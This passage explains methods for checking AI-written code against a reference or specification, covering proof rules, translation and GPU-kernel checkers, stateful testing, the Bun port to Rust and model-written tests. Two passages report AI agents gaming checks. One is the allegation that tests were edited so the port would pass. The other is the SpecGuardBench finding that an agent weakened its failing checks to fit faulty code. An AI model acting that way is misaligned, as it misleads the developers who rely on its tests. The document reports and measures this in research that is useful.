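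Suppose the tester had written only the first line of the invariant, that both programs have the same *kept*. The solver could then start a pass with *kept* = [1,2] and x = 1. The candidate keeps x and the reference drops it, so the proof fails. But no sorted list leads to this state, because a 1 can't come after a 2. The solver has returned values for the middle of a run, not a differentiating input. The programs agree on every sorted list, and the proof failed only because the invariant was too weak.

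If the specification permits unsorted lists, the list [1,2,1] leads to this state, and the fault is real. A tester should therefore treat a failed proof as inconclusive until someone finds a complete, permitted input and runs both programs on it.

Failures of this kind also occur when a checker replaces a function with a contract, a short statement of what the function guarantees. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that shrinks a box. A contract might guarantee that the width falls by 2 but guarantee nothing about the height, which is enough to check code that reads only the width. If the code also reads the height, the solver may choose a height that the real function never produces, and the check fails on a case that cannot occur.

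Finding a strong enough invariant or contract used to require an expert or a specialised search. Charalambous and colleagues have a language model propose contracts, and a verifier then checks each one against the old version of the function. A wrong proposal wastes time but can't lead to a false proof. On EqBench-C, a set of program pairs labelled as equivalent or different, their checker gave no false proofs of equivalence. It also found nine pairs that the benchmark wrongly labels as equivalent.

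### The rule of Godlin and Strichman

For two programs with a similar structure, a standard invariant is often enough. Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, introduced a proof rule based on this idea. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, explain how a tool called RVT applies it:

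1. It rewrites each loop as a recursive function.
2. It replaces the recursive calls in both programs with calls to the same unknown function U. The solver knows only that U returns equal results for equal inputs.
3. It checks whether the two function bodies, which no longer contain loops or recursion, return equal results for all equal inputs.

If they do, the original functions are equivalent. The argument is induction again: assuming that the inner calls agree, the outer calls agree too.

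Suppose one function adds up a list as first item + sum of the rest, and another as sum of the rest + first item. After step 2, the solver compares first + U(rest) with U(rest) + first. These are equal whatever U is, so the functions agree on lists of every length.

The rule works poorly when the programs make their recursive calls on different inputs. Sayedoff and Strichman use the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 as an example. One function computes F(n) as F(n − 1) + F(n − 2), and an equivalent one computes it as 2 × F(n − 2) + F(n − 3). For n = 4, the solver compares U(3) + U(2) with 2 × U(2) + U(1). It may assign U(1) = 1, U(2) = 1 and U(3) = 7, which gives 8 and 3, so the proof fails. But 4 is not a differentiating input, because both real functions return 3.

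Here RVT can repair the proof by expanding the call for n − 1 once, after which both functions call themselves on n − 2 and n − 3. It handles the smallest values of n separately. This kind of expansion doesn't help if one program adds up an array from the front and the other from the back, even though they always return the same sum over the integers. The basic rule can't prove the sorted-list example either, because it has no way to include the fact that *kept* is in increasing order.

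The rule proves only partial equivalence, meaning the two programs return the same result whenever both stop. A candidate that runs forever on some input could still pass, so Godlin and Strichman provide a separate rule for proving that two programs stop on the same inputs.

*Regression verification*, a later article by Godlin and Strichman, argues that the standard invariant is enough in most practical cases when the two programs are closely related versions. AI-written code may not fit that description. A model asked for fast or idiomatic code often reorganises the loops, and the invariant then has to describe a less obvious relation between the two programs.

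### Proofs for AI-translated code

Kim, Ryu and Hong tested whether AI agents can find such relations. They had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 small C programs, averaging 13 lines each, into Rust. Their tool, R2C2, compiles both versions to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol then writes a proof, including the loop invariants, and the proof assistant Rocq checks every step.

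R2C2 proves refinement, which means that the C program allows everything the Rust program can do. To report that refinement fails, the agent must supply an input, and R2C2 runs both programs on it.

In one example, both programs sort a copy of an array and look for equal neighbours. The C loop counts an index i up from 1, while the Rust version slides a window over pairs of neighbouring items. The invariant is that the two sorted copies are equal and the Rust window starts at i − 1. On each pass both programs compare the same pair, so they either both stop with the same answer or both continue.

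Kim and colleagues ran two earlier tools on the same translations. VERT combines random tests with a bounded check that unrolls loops up to 14 times. RustAssure explores paths symbolically, with arrays of 100 items and a time limit.

| Tool | Passed | Difference reported | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

A pass from R2C2 is a proof that covers inputs of every permitted length, but only three of the 26 differences it reports are genuine. The other 23 occur on inputs that cause undefined behaviour in the C program, mostly integer overflow, which became defined when the program was compiled to LLVM IR. Those inputs lie outside the precondition, so the 23 translations are neither proved nor refuted. The most accurate count is therefore 486 proved, 3 refuted and 30 inconclusive.

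One of the three genuine errors involves the extremely long string. The other two appear when the computer can't provide the requested memory. The C function then returns normally, with a null pointer in place of the data, while the Rust function stops with an error. Neither VERT nor RustAssure produced a valid input for any of the three errors.

Most of the gap between the tools comes from VERT's false alarms rather than the bound. VERT reported differences for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none was genuine. In 65 cases it had used invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. In another 32 it required identical results where refinement was enough, and in 23 its own preprocessing had changed the program. R2C2 found no translation that went wrong on a short, ordinary input, so these results don't contradict the small-scope hypothesis.

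The average check took 23 minutes and cost $2.91. The most expensive, for a program with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. Larger programs can take even longer. For an image compression library with 312 lines of C, R2C2 took 12.6 hours to validate the function that reads files and 7 hours for the one that writes them. The proofs also depend on hand-chosen preconditions and models of library functions, and a mistake in either could make a proof cover the wrong thing.

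### GPU kernels with fixed sizes

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor, often as thousands of parallel threads. Kernels for machine learning usually work on tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers) whose sizes are known in advance, so their loops run a known number of times and can be unrolled completely. Unrolling them is difficult, however, because a tensor may have millions of elements.

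The usual check for generated kernels is differential testing on random tensors. *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks, checked 100 kernels with five random tests each and with 100 each. The extra tests changed no verdicts, and 50 kernels passed all the tests in both cases.

Those results do not mean that the passing kernels were correct. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examined 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's tests. Its tool, Dirigo, selects one position in the output and uses an SMT solver to check whether the kernel and the reference agree there for all input values. It repeats this for other positions until its time runs out.

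In one task, the program adds up 64 numbers and passes the sum through GELU, a function that is almost flat for strongly negative values. The AI-written kernel stopped its summing loop one step early and added only half of the numbers. With random inputs, the full and partial sums were both so negative that GELU returned nearly the same value for each. Biberstein and colleagues sampled 400,000 output positions and saw no difference above 0.0005, well within the test's tolerance of 0.01. A solver can choose inputs that make the sums positive, which makes the error obvious.

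| Dirigo's result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Faulty | 600 |
| Correct at every position checked (at least five) | 3,341 |
| Timeout | 1,175 |
| Unsupported feature | 1,872 |

About 44% of the kernels therefore received no verdict. Checking only some output positions is not a full proof either. In longer runs, Biberstein and colleagues checked every position for 1,646 kernels, but they estimate that checking some of the others would take up to seven years.

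Of the 600 faulty kernels, 374 break the rules of GPU programming, for example because two threads access the same memory without coordination. Such a kernel may still return the right answer on the hardware at hand. The other 226 gave clearly wrong results when the researchers ran them on the solver's inputs, so 226 is the firmer count of divergences, or about 3% of all the kernels. Even this count includes many near-duplicates, since 135 of the 226 come from three tasks. Dirigo also reported 221 differences that it could not confirm by running the programs, and the researchers rightly left these out.

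Fixed sizes are also a bound. A proof for one tensor size doesn't cover another, so a kernel reused with a new size needs a new check. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a checker with the same restriction. Within that restriction, it proves that Volta always reaches the right verdict for a defined class of kernels with known sizes, branches and memory addresses. Like Dirigo's results, this guarantee applies to exact real numbers. Volta also compares the work of corresponding groups of threads, so it can't check a kernel that divides the work between groups differently.

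*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write proofs for kernels, much as R2C2 does for Rust, and the proof assistant Lean checks them. LARK certified 10 of 12 simpler kernels written by an agent using GLM 5.3, and all five more complex ones written by an agent using Claude Opus 5.5. It also certified nine of ten kernels from open-source software for running language models, and found a previously unknown coordination fault in the tenth. The researchers state that a rejection alone does not show whether a kernel is correct, so the two simpler kernels without certificates count as inconclusive. LARK also assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited memory, so a certified kernel could still write outside the memory it was given.

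## Why the search fails for stateful programs

A stateful program receives a sequence of operations, rather than a single input that arrives all at once, such as a list, a database or a tensor. Its input also includes the starting state, which is everything it already holds in memory, files or a database.

Two stateful programs are observationally equivalent if every permitted sequence of operations, run from the same starting state, produces the same observations in both. Observations are whatever a user can see under the specification, such as return values, errors and network messages. How the programs store their data doesn't matter, so one may use a sorted list and the other a hash table.

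### An object that forgets

Duplicate removal becomes stateful if the items arrive one at a time. Suppose the specification asks for an object with a method *add(x)*, which returns True if x is new and False if someone has added it before. A model writes this candidate:

```python
class Seen:
    def __init__(self):
        self.recent = []

    def add(self, x):
        if x in self.recent:
            return False
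        self.recent.append(x)
        self.recent = self.recent[-8:]
        return True
```

The object stores only the last eight new items, as *dedupe_window* does with W = 8. The shortest differentiating input therefore has W + 2 = 10 calls, so any test that makes fewer than ten calls on a fresh object passes, whatever values it uses.

A ten-call sequence exposes the fault only if the first nine values all differ, so that the object forgets the first one, and the tenth repeats it. With ten possible values, there are 10 × 9 × … × 2 = 10! ways to choose the first nine, and one way to choose the last. The share of ten-call sequences that expose the fault is

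10! / 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,756

A tester would need about 8,300 random sequences of this length for a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the tester instead keeps calling the same object in one long sequence, with random values from the same ten, the fault appears after about 27 calls on average. But random values from all 64-bit integers almost never repeat, and the candidate is correct on every sequence without repeats.

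The starting state matters too. If the program loads nine saved items into the object at startup, a single call can expose the fault. Test suites usually create a fresh object for each test, which stops one test from affecting the next but also keeps the call sequences short.

A bounded checker can cover every sequence of calls up to a fixed length, but a limit of nine calls would miss this fault. A bound on loop iterations can miss faults in the same way.

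### How long a separating sequence has to be

The question has a definite answer for finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of states and respond to each input by producing an output and moving to a next state. A machine is deterministic if the current state and the input determine both the output and the next state. If *add* accepts only ten values, a correct object is a machine with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each set of values it may have received.

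If two deterministic machines with n₁ and n₂ states behave differently, some sequence of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 inputs distinguishes them. The proof starts with all n₁ + n₂ states in one group and splits it step by step. After k steps, two states share a group only if no sequence of k inputs distinguishes them. Each split depends only on the groups from the previous step, so once a step splits nothing, later steps won't either. Until then, each step adds at least one group. There can't be more groups than states, so the splitting ends within n₁ + n₂ − 1 steps. If the two starting states still share a group, the machines are equivalent.

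The bound can be far higher than necessary. The state of the forgetful object is an ordered list of up to eight different values, so there are 2,606,501 states when there are ten possible values. The bound is then 2,607,524 calls, although ten calls are enough.

The argument also requires a full description of both machines. A tester who can only call the candidate needs a test suite and an assumption about how many states the candidate has. Chow and Vasilevskii independently found a way to build such a suite, the W-method. It takes a number k, the most states that the candidate may have beyond those of the specification. In the formula given by *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), each test joins three parts:

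1. a sequence from the state cover P, which contains one route to each state of the specification;
2. any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs;
3. a sequence from the characterization set W, whose members together tell any two states of the specification apart.

With only two values, a and b, a correct object has four states. P contains the empty sequence, a, b, and a followed by b. W contains a and b, because adding a value reveals whether the object has seen it. If k = 0, the middle part is empty, a or b, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 tests, some of them repeats. A candidate that passes all 24 and has at most four states is equivalent to the specification. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) stresses how strong this guarantee is, since passing a finite suite shows that the outputs are correct for infinitely many inputs.

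The middle part causes the difficulty. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) says the worst-case length of a test suite is proportional to pᵏ⁺¹n³ for p inputs, n states and k extra states, so each extra state can multiply the length by p. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the program, and calls the exponential factor unavoidable.

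For the object with ten values, the method produces 1,024 × 11 × 10 = 112,640 tests if k = 0, and about 1.1 million if k = 1. But k = 1 is a very small allowance for software. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that each additional Boolean variable can double the number of extra states. A single unnecessary Boolean could turn 1,024 states into 2,048, and allowing for those 1,024 extra states would require more than 10¹⁰²⁵ tests.

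The suite for k = 0 does catch the forgetful object. P has to include a route to the state in which the object has seen nine values, and W then adds the first of them again. The guarantee doesn't apply, because the candidate has far more than 1,024 states, but visiting every state of the specification is still useful. However, the longest test has 12 calls, so a candidate that worked correctly for 12 calls and then broke would pass.

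### When two correct runs differ

The theory of deterministic machines assumes that the same sequence of inputs always gives the same observations. Real programs often break this assumption without being wrong, so a tester who compares their observations directly gets false alarms.

Clocks can make two correct programs return different answers. Suppose the object should discard each item after an hour. If a tester calls the candidate and the reference program a millisecond apart, one call may come before the deadline and the other after it.

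Files remain after a run, so if both programs write to the same folder, the second to run starts with whatever the first left behind. The tester has to give each program its own copy of the starting files.

External services are harder to copy. A payment service may reject the second of two identical charges as a duplicate, so a tester can't send it both programs' requests. Testers usually replay recorded responses instead. But if the candidate program combines two requests into one, the recording has no response to the combined request, and the test fails even if the change is harmless.

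Some specifications leave a choice open. Suppose a program must give each customer a random identifier. Given the same three orders by two customers, two programs might return 7f3, 7f3, a20 and 11c, 11c, 9be. The tester can replace the first identifier in each output with id1 wherever it appears, and the next new one with id2, so that both outputs become id1, id1, id2. Deleting the identifiers would also make the outputs equal, but the tester would then miss a candidate that assigned an order to the wrong customer.

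In a concurrent program, the search must also cover the order of events. Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test run follows only one of them. The forgetful object has a second fault, which no sequence of calls from a single thread can expose. If two threads call *add(5)* at once, both may find that 5 is missing before either stores it, and both then return True.

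### Testing against a model

State-machine property tests replace hand-written sequences with random ones. The tester writes a simple model of the program, in this case an ordinary set that holds every value added. A testing library then does the following:

1. It creates a fresh object and an empty model.
2. It chooses an operation that the specification permits in the current state, with random arguments.
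3. It runs the operation on both and compares the results.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results differ or the sequence reaches its maximum length.
5. If they differ, it shrinks the sequence, as in differential testing.

A failing run of the forgetful object shrinks to ten calls, such as calls with 1 to 9 in order and then with 1 again. Shrinking is harder when calls depend on each other. For example, removing the call that opens a file makes every later read from that file invalid.

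The method can't reach a state that needs more calls than the maximum sequence length. If the object stored at most 10,000 items, exposing that limit would take at least 10,002 calls. Hypothesis, a widely used Python testing library, stops each sequence after 50 steps by default. The tester can raise that number, but has to suspect a large threshold first. A good generator also reuses earlier argument values, because independent draws from a large range would rarely repeat one.

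Concurrent calls need a different comparison, because the model can only process one call at a time. Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing introduced the standard criterion, linearizability. A run is linearizable if each call can be assigned a moment between its start and its return when it takes effect, such that the model gives the same results when it processes the calls in the order of those moments.

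When two threads call *add(5)* at once on a new object, one call must return True and the other False, but either thread may get True. A direct comparison with one run of a reference program would wrongly reject one of the two correct outcomes. A linearizability checker accepts both outcomes. It rejects a run in which both calls return True, because no sequential order of the calls produces that result. It also rejects a run in which one thread receives False before the other thread starts.

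The checker may have to try many orders, since ten calls that all overlap have 3,628,800 possible orders, although a good checker can skip most of them. The check also covers only the recorded run, so the faulty object passes if the two threads never reach the critical lines at the same moment during testing. For some systems, the criterion is too strict. A database whose specification allows it to return slightly old data can fail the check without violating that specification.

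### Simulation and recorded traces

Deterministic simulation makes rare timings easier to produce and repeat. The tester runs the program with a simulated clock, network, disk and thread scheduler, all driven by one random number generator. The generator's starting number, the seed, determines the whole run, so if seed 4,817 leads to a failure, running the program with that seed again reproduces it. The simulator can also skip a one-hour wait or cut a connection between any two steps.

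Simulation works only if the program gets its time, files and messages through the simulator. A single library that reads the real clock or starts its own threads can make the run unrepeatable, so developers usually have to design a program for simulation from the beginning. The simulated disk may also behave better than a real one. The simulator only produces runs, so it still needs an oracle to decide whether the result is right.

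Running the candidate and the reference with the same random seed doesn't guarantee the same conditions. If the candidate sends one more message than the reference, it uses an extra random number, which may change every later delay and failure. The tester has to give the events separate sources of randomness, or check each run against the specification instead of comparing the two runs.

Trace checking does the latter. The program records a trace of its operations and their results as it runs, and a checker tests whether a formal model permits that trace. The model is often written in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and permitted steps. For the object, the model's state is the set S of values already added. A call *add(x)* must return True if x is not in S, and then puts x into S. In the ten-call example, S already contains 1 when the last call returns True, so no permitted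 step matches the trace.

The model can also handle missing information. Suppose a client calls *add(5)* over a network and the connection breaks before the answer arrives. The trace doesn't record whether the object stored 5, so the checker keeps both possibilities. If the client tries again, either answer is acceptable, but from then on the object must contain 5. If a further *add(5)* returns True, no possible state remains and the trace violates the model. Tracking every possibility can take a lot of computation, because 20 lost answers about different values leave more than a million possible states.

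A trace that fits the model is evidence about that run only. The result also depends on how the run was recorded. If the program logs a change before making it, the check can reject a correct run or accept a faulty one. Trace checking is still useful in practice because it can use traces from a system in real use, including sequences that no tester would have thought of.

### The Bun port

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser. It also installs packages, combines source files for publication and runs tests. In May 2026, its founder Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors. He describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the agents used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so his account is not an independent evaluation.

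The translation took 11 days. Sumner asked for a mechanical port that kept the old structure and changed as little behaviour as possible. Other agents reviewed the changes, but passing the test suite was the main criterion for whether the port was ready to merge. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had tried some commands by hand. He regarded the merge as a commitment to the new code but did not yet consider the code ready for release.

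By July, the port had produced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Two of the four that Sumner describes in detail depend on state.

One is much like the forgetful object. Bun keeps a table of long filenames that grows while it runs. The Zig version had room for 8.4 million, but the agents left in a placeholder value that reduced this to 270,272. Small projects never reached the new limit, but some real ones did, and Bun crashed. The smaller limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig version. A perfect port would have had the same error, but its higher limit would have kept the error from being triggered.

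The other bug affected Bun's development server, which updates a page when a programmer edits a file. In the Zig code, an assertion, which is a statement that checks whether a condition holds, also added a file to an internal record. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler keeps in debug builds but removes from release builds. Debug builds therefore worked correctly, but release builds did not add the file to the record. In some React projects, the page failed later, when an edit made the server look for the missing entry.

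The remaining two bugs can occur without any special history. Reading certain text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program, and one command printed the package name *oxfmt* as *oxfmtr*. Better coverage of ordinary inputs could have caught both.

Nineteen is a small number for half a million lines, but it includes only faults that somebody noticed. The stable release followed on 20 August. Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) labelled at least 13 more faults as regressions in version 1.4.0. Several of them depend on timing or on earlier calls, as do some older faults that the same release fixed:

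| Fault | Conditions that expose it | Labelled a regression |
|---|---|---|
| A web request gives up too early | A time limit of four seconds or less | Yes |
| A download loses its end | The server closes the connection while the client is still uploading | Yes |
| Switching a connection to WebSocket fails | The program waits for another task first | Yes |
| Every request opens a new secure connection | Several requests with a custom identity check | Yes |
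| A built-in browser view hangs | 64 earlier views in the same process | No |
| Listing a folder fails | Another process deletes a subfolder during the listing | No |

Detecting the fault with secure connections also depends on what the tester observes. Every request can return the right data, so comparing return values would miss the fault, and the tester would have to count connections.

The notes don't establish how many of the 13 come from the port. According to *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026), the release also contained rewritten modules for two web protocols and fixes for more than 2,900 issues. Some differences may not be mistakes. The Japanese blog post *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026) lists four things that stopped working after an upgrade to 1.4.4. For example, reading from a paused stream used to return everything in the buffer but now returns one piece at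 a time, so a program that reads only once loses the rest. The post refers readers to an official list of breaking changes, and this change may well be deliberate.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics say developers changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but this doesn't rule out edits. Some edits would be justified. For example, one test required an error for a settings file with 25,000 nested levels, and the Rust version failed it because it used less memory per level and could read the file. Checking whether any other edits were equally harmless would require comparing the test files before and after the port.

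Other evidence favours the port. Prisma, a company that offers database tools and hosting, ran one script on both versions. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions on the Zig version, but peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions on the Rust version. Prisma also found that a group of database connections no longer froze when a paused server resumed. The memory growth and the freezing were faults in the reference program that appeared only after particular earlier events, so a strict equivalence check would have counted the repairs as divergences.

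The port was also in heavy use before its stable release. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to it in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy. Use on this scale covers many more sequences than a test suite can, but users are a weak oracle because they report crashes and obvious errors and may never notice a connection that closes slightly too early.

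Bun's developers later used a stricter check for a smaller port, a TypeScript type checker. The port passed all 51,210 official conformance tests, but Sumner (2026) says in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex. The team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects, for instance by leaving out required packages, and compared the port's output with that of the official type checker. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. This comparison suits a type checker, which reads a fixed set of files and prints a list of errors. Comparing two versions of all of Bun this way would require controlling the clock, the network and the order of events.

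## Checking code when there is no reference program

Bun's developers could compare the port with the Zig version, and their type checker with the official one. Most new code has no such counterpart, so a tester has to use the specification to decide whether the code's output is correct. The tester can write down properties that every correct output must have, ask a language model to write tests or judge outputs, compare several generated programs with each other, or state the specification formally and prove that the program meets it.

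### Properties checked on generated inputs

In property-based testing, the tester writes a general statement about the output instead of storing answers. A library then generates permitted inputs and checks the statement on each one. When a check fails, the library shrinks the input, as in differential testing. Here are two properties for duplicate removal, written for the Python library Hypothesis:

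```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

number_lists = st.lists(st.integers(0, 9))

@given(number_lists)
def test_no_repeats(items):
    out = dedupe(items)
    assert len(out) == len(set(out))

@given(number_lists)
def test_same_values(items):
    assert set(dedupe(items)) == set(items)
```

The faulty candidate compares each item only with the last one kept, so it fails the first test on lists such as [0,1,0]. A program that always returns an empty list passes that test but fails the second on any non-empty input.

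| Program | Output for [1,2,1] | No repeats | Same values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty candidate | [1,2,1] | Fails | Passes |
| Always returns an empty list | [] | Passes | Fails |
| Keeps last occurrences | [2,1] | Passes | Passes |
| Correct program | [1,2] | Passes | Passes |

Both properties accept a program that keeps last occurrences, because neither constrains order. A third property can require the output items to be in the order in which they first appear in the input. For the input [1,2,1], that program returns [2,1], which fails because 1 first appears before 2. Together, the three properties allow exactly one output for each input list, so they express the whole specification.

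The choice of inputs still matters. These lists contain at most ten different values, so a program that remembers only the last ten items it kept would pass however long the tests ran, because it can fail only on lists with at least 11 different values.

For many programs, a complete set of properties is hard to find. A sorting function has simple ones, and so does an encoder, whose output should decode to the original input. For a tax calculation, the only property that determines the correct result may be the calculation itself.

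A tester can also make a property so strong that it rejects correct code. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a language model write sets of properties from short task descriptions. These caught 28 of 30 faulty programs, but two of the 15 sets rejected a correct program. Both required an error for the Roman numeral IIII. This was a reasonable guess, since people normally write 4 as IV, but the specification prohibits only invalid characters.

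### Tests written from the rules

The same experiment compared what a model needs to know to write good tests. Each of its eight main tasks had a short description that left out some of the rules. For example, a function that forces a number into a range should raise an error if the lower limit is above the upper one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs from the descriptions, and 30 of these broke at least one rule. A model then wrote tests without seeing the programs:

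| What the test writer worked from | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0 |
| Description only, twice as many tests | 3 |
| Description, after first dividing the task into behaviours | 2 |
| Description, with an instruction to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| Description, as properties checked on random inputs | 28 |
| All the rules, in one paragraph | 27 |
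| All the rules, as a list with one test each | 30 |

Hamidi and colleagues found that model-written tests detect very few hard faults, mainly because the tests record what the faulty code does. Here the test writer had no access to the code, so its low scores came instead from a lack of information about the rules. Doubling the number of tests barely helped.

This result is partly to be expected, because a tester who has the missing rules will naturally find more violations of them. The models that wrote the programs hadn't seen those rules, so many of the 30 faults come from ambiguity rather than error. The 30 programs also come from only five tasks. On eight other tasks, where the difficulty was in the algorithm, the models made no mistakes in 45 programs. The experiment therefore can't show whether written rules help to find a logical mistake like the one in the duplicate-removal candidate.

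The false alarms are more informative. On three further tasks, the tests written without the rules failed correct code in 33% of checks, and the tests written with them never did. One task was to turn a positive integer into the name of a spreadsheet column. All three test suites written without the rules checked that 0 produces an error, but the reference returns an empty string. The precondition excludes 0, so either behaviour is acceptable. When Haeri and Ghelichi used functions from Python's standard library as the oracle, the false-alarm rate was 68% without the rules and again zero with them.

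Written rules help only to the extent that they are complete and correct. After the researchers deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty programs instead of all 30. After they added a wrong rule that described the faulty behavior as correct, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests had a wrong expected result. A correct rule can also lead to a useless test. One rule required a chunk size of at least 1, and the model tested it with 0. The faulty program already raised an error for 0, so the test did not reveal that the program accepted −1.

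### Judging an output without seeing the code

Instead of predicting the right output, a model can judge an output that the candidate has already produced. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, present a tool called TRAILS that does this:

1. A language model reads the specification and lists three scenarios that the program should handle.
2. The model writes inputs for each scenario, and TRAILS runs the candidate on them. If the candidate crashes, the model tries to repair the input. After three attempts, TRAILS skips the scenario.
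3. TRAILS keeps up to three inputs per scenario and drops those that execute the same lines of code as another.
4. A model gets the specification, one input and the candidate's output, and decides whether the output is correct. It does not get the code.
5. TRAILS accepts the candidate if the share of outputs judged correct is high enough. A threshold of 0.8 worked best overall.

Hiding the code keeps the model from simply following its logic. In one task, a program had to name the winner of a coin game between Alice and Bob. A model that could read the faulty program traced its steps and agreed that Bob wins from one position. When the model saw only the specification, the position and the answer "Bob", it worked out that Alice moves first and should win.

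The researchers tested three open models that fit on a consumer graphics card. They graded the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses. On problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming-contest benchmark, TRAILS scored between 0.51 and 0.66, while the same models scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when they read the code and reasoned step by step. On a harder set, TRAILS scored between 0.25 and 0.43, and step-by-step reasoning scored between 0.19 and 0.33.

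The improvement of up to 39% reported in the abstract is a rise from 0.19 to 0.26, so the verdicts were still weak. TRAILS also used 12 to 22 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Stronger models would probably give better verdicts.

Even with better models, the threshold can let through a program that produces a wrong output. With nine inputs, one output judged wrong leaves a score of 8/9, or 0.89, and TRAILS accepts the candidate. A single wrong output should be enough to reject a program, and tolerating one makes sense only because the judge sometimes makes mistakes. Where possible, a person should check the rejected output against the specification before accepting the program.

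TRAILS can miss faults that crash the program. One candidate program was supposed to count the steps needed to turn one number, x, into another, y. It worked when x was no larger than y, but called itself forever when x was larger. TRAILS correctly listed that scenario, but every input for it crashed the program, so TRAILS discarded them all as invalid. The remaining outputs were right, and the candidate passed. In another case, the models rarely generated the scenario that exposed the fault, which involved substrings that start after the first character.

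### Checks fitted to the program at hand

An agent that writes tests for a real project can usually read the code it is testing. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much that code influences the tests. It splits the specifications of 30 features from 13 Python projects into 291 requirements. For each one, an agent gets the requirement, the project and one implementation, and must write both the test scenarios and the checks to apply to them, using the requirement as the standard.

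The benchmark runs the agent's checks on three kinds of program:

- the developers' implementation, which is correct;
- a version that breaks the requirement in a way the project's own tests miss;
- alternative versions that behave differently elsewhere but still meet the requirement.

Alternative correct programs reveal checks that are too strict. For example, if the only requirement for duplicate removal is that the output has no repeats, a check that expects exactly [1,2] for the list [1,2,1] accepts the developers' program but wrongly rejects one that returns [2,1].

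| Model | Broken version rejected | A valid version rejected | Every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 score about the same when false rejects count, but GPT-5.6 Sol would be well ahead if the benchmark counted only the broken versions rejected. The researchers also supplied scenarios known to expose the faults each model had missed. With these scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks caught about two thirds of the broken versions they had missed before. Checks by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught only about a quarter, so better scenarios would not have fixed most of those two models' misses.

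The false rejects may be less harmful than they seem. Zhong and colleagues made each alternative by breaking a neighbouring requirement, so it contains a fault, but not one covered by the requirement under test. Rejecting such a program could be useful in a real project. In a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks rejected a valid version in 21, but rejected the developers' implementation in only 4.

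A second experiment gives stronger evidence that agents fit their checks to the code. The researchers repeated the 100 tasks but showed the agents the broken version instead of the developers' correct implementation. The share of tasks in which every verdict was right fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 rejected the broken version in 33 tasks, down from 66. When its checks failed on the code it had been shown, it usually treated the checks as wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6 Sol usually treated the code as wrong and found nearly as many faults as before, but its checks now rejected the developers' correct implementation in 29 tasks. The same conditions arise whenever someone asks an agent to test new code that is faulty.

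### Disagreement among several programs

If a model writes several programs for the same task, a tester can compare them with each other. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a measure with a mathematical guarantee. Draw a permitted input at random and define:

- the error E, the probability that a program the model writes gives a wrong output on it;
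- the incoherence I, the probability that two independently written programs give different outputs on it.

Assume that each input has one right output. If two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one is wrong can't be more than E + E. Therefore

I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2

The tester can estimate I by running the programs, without knowing the correct outputs. Half of I is a lower bound on the error.

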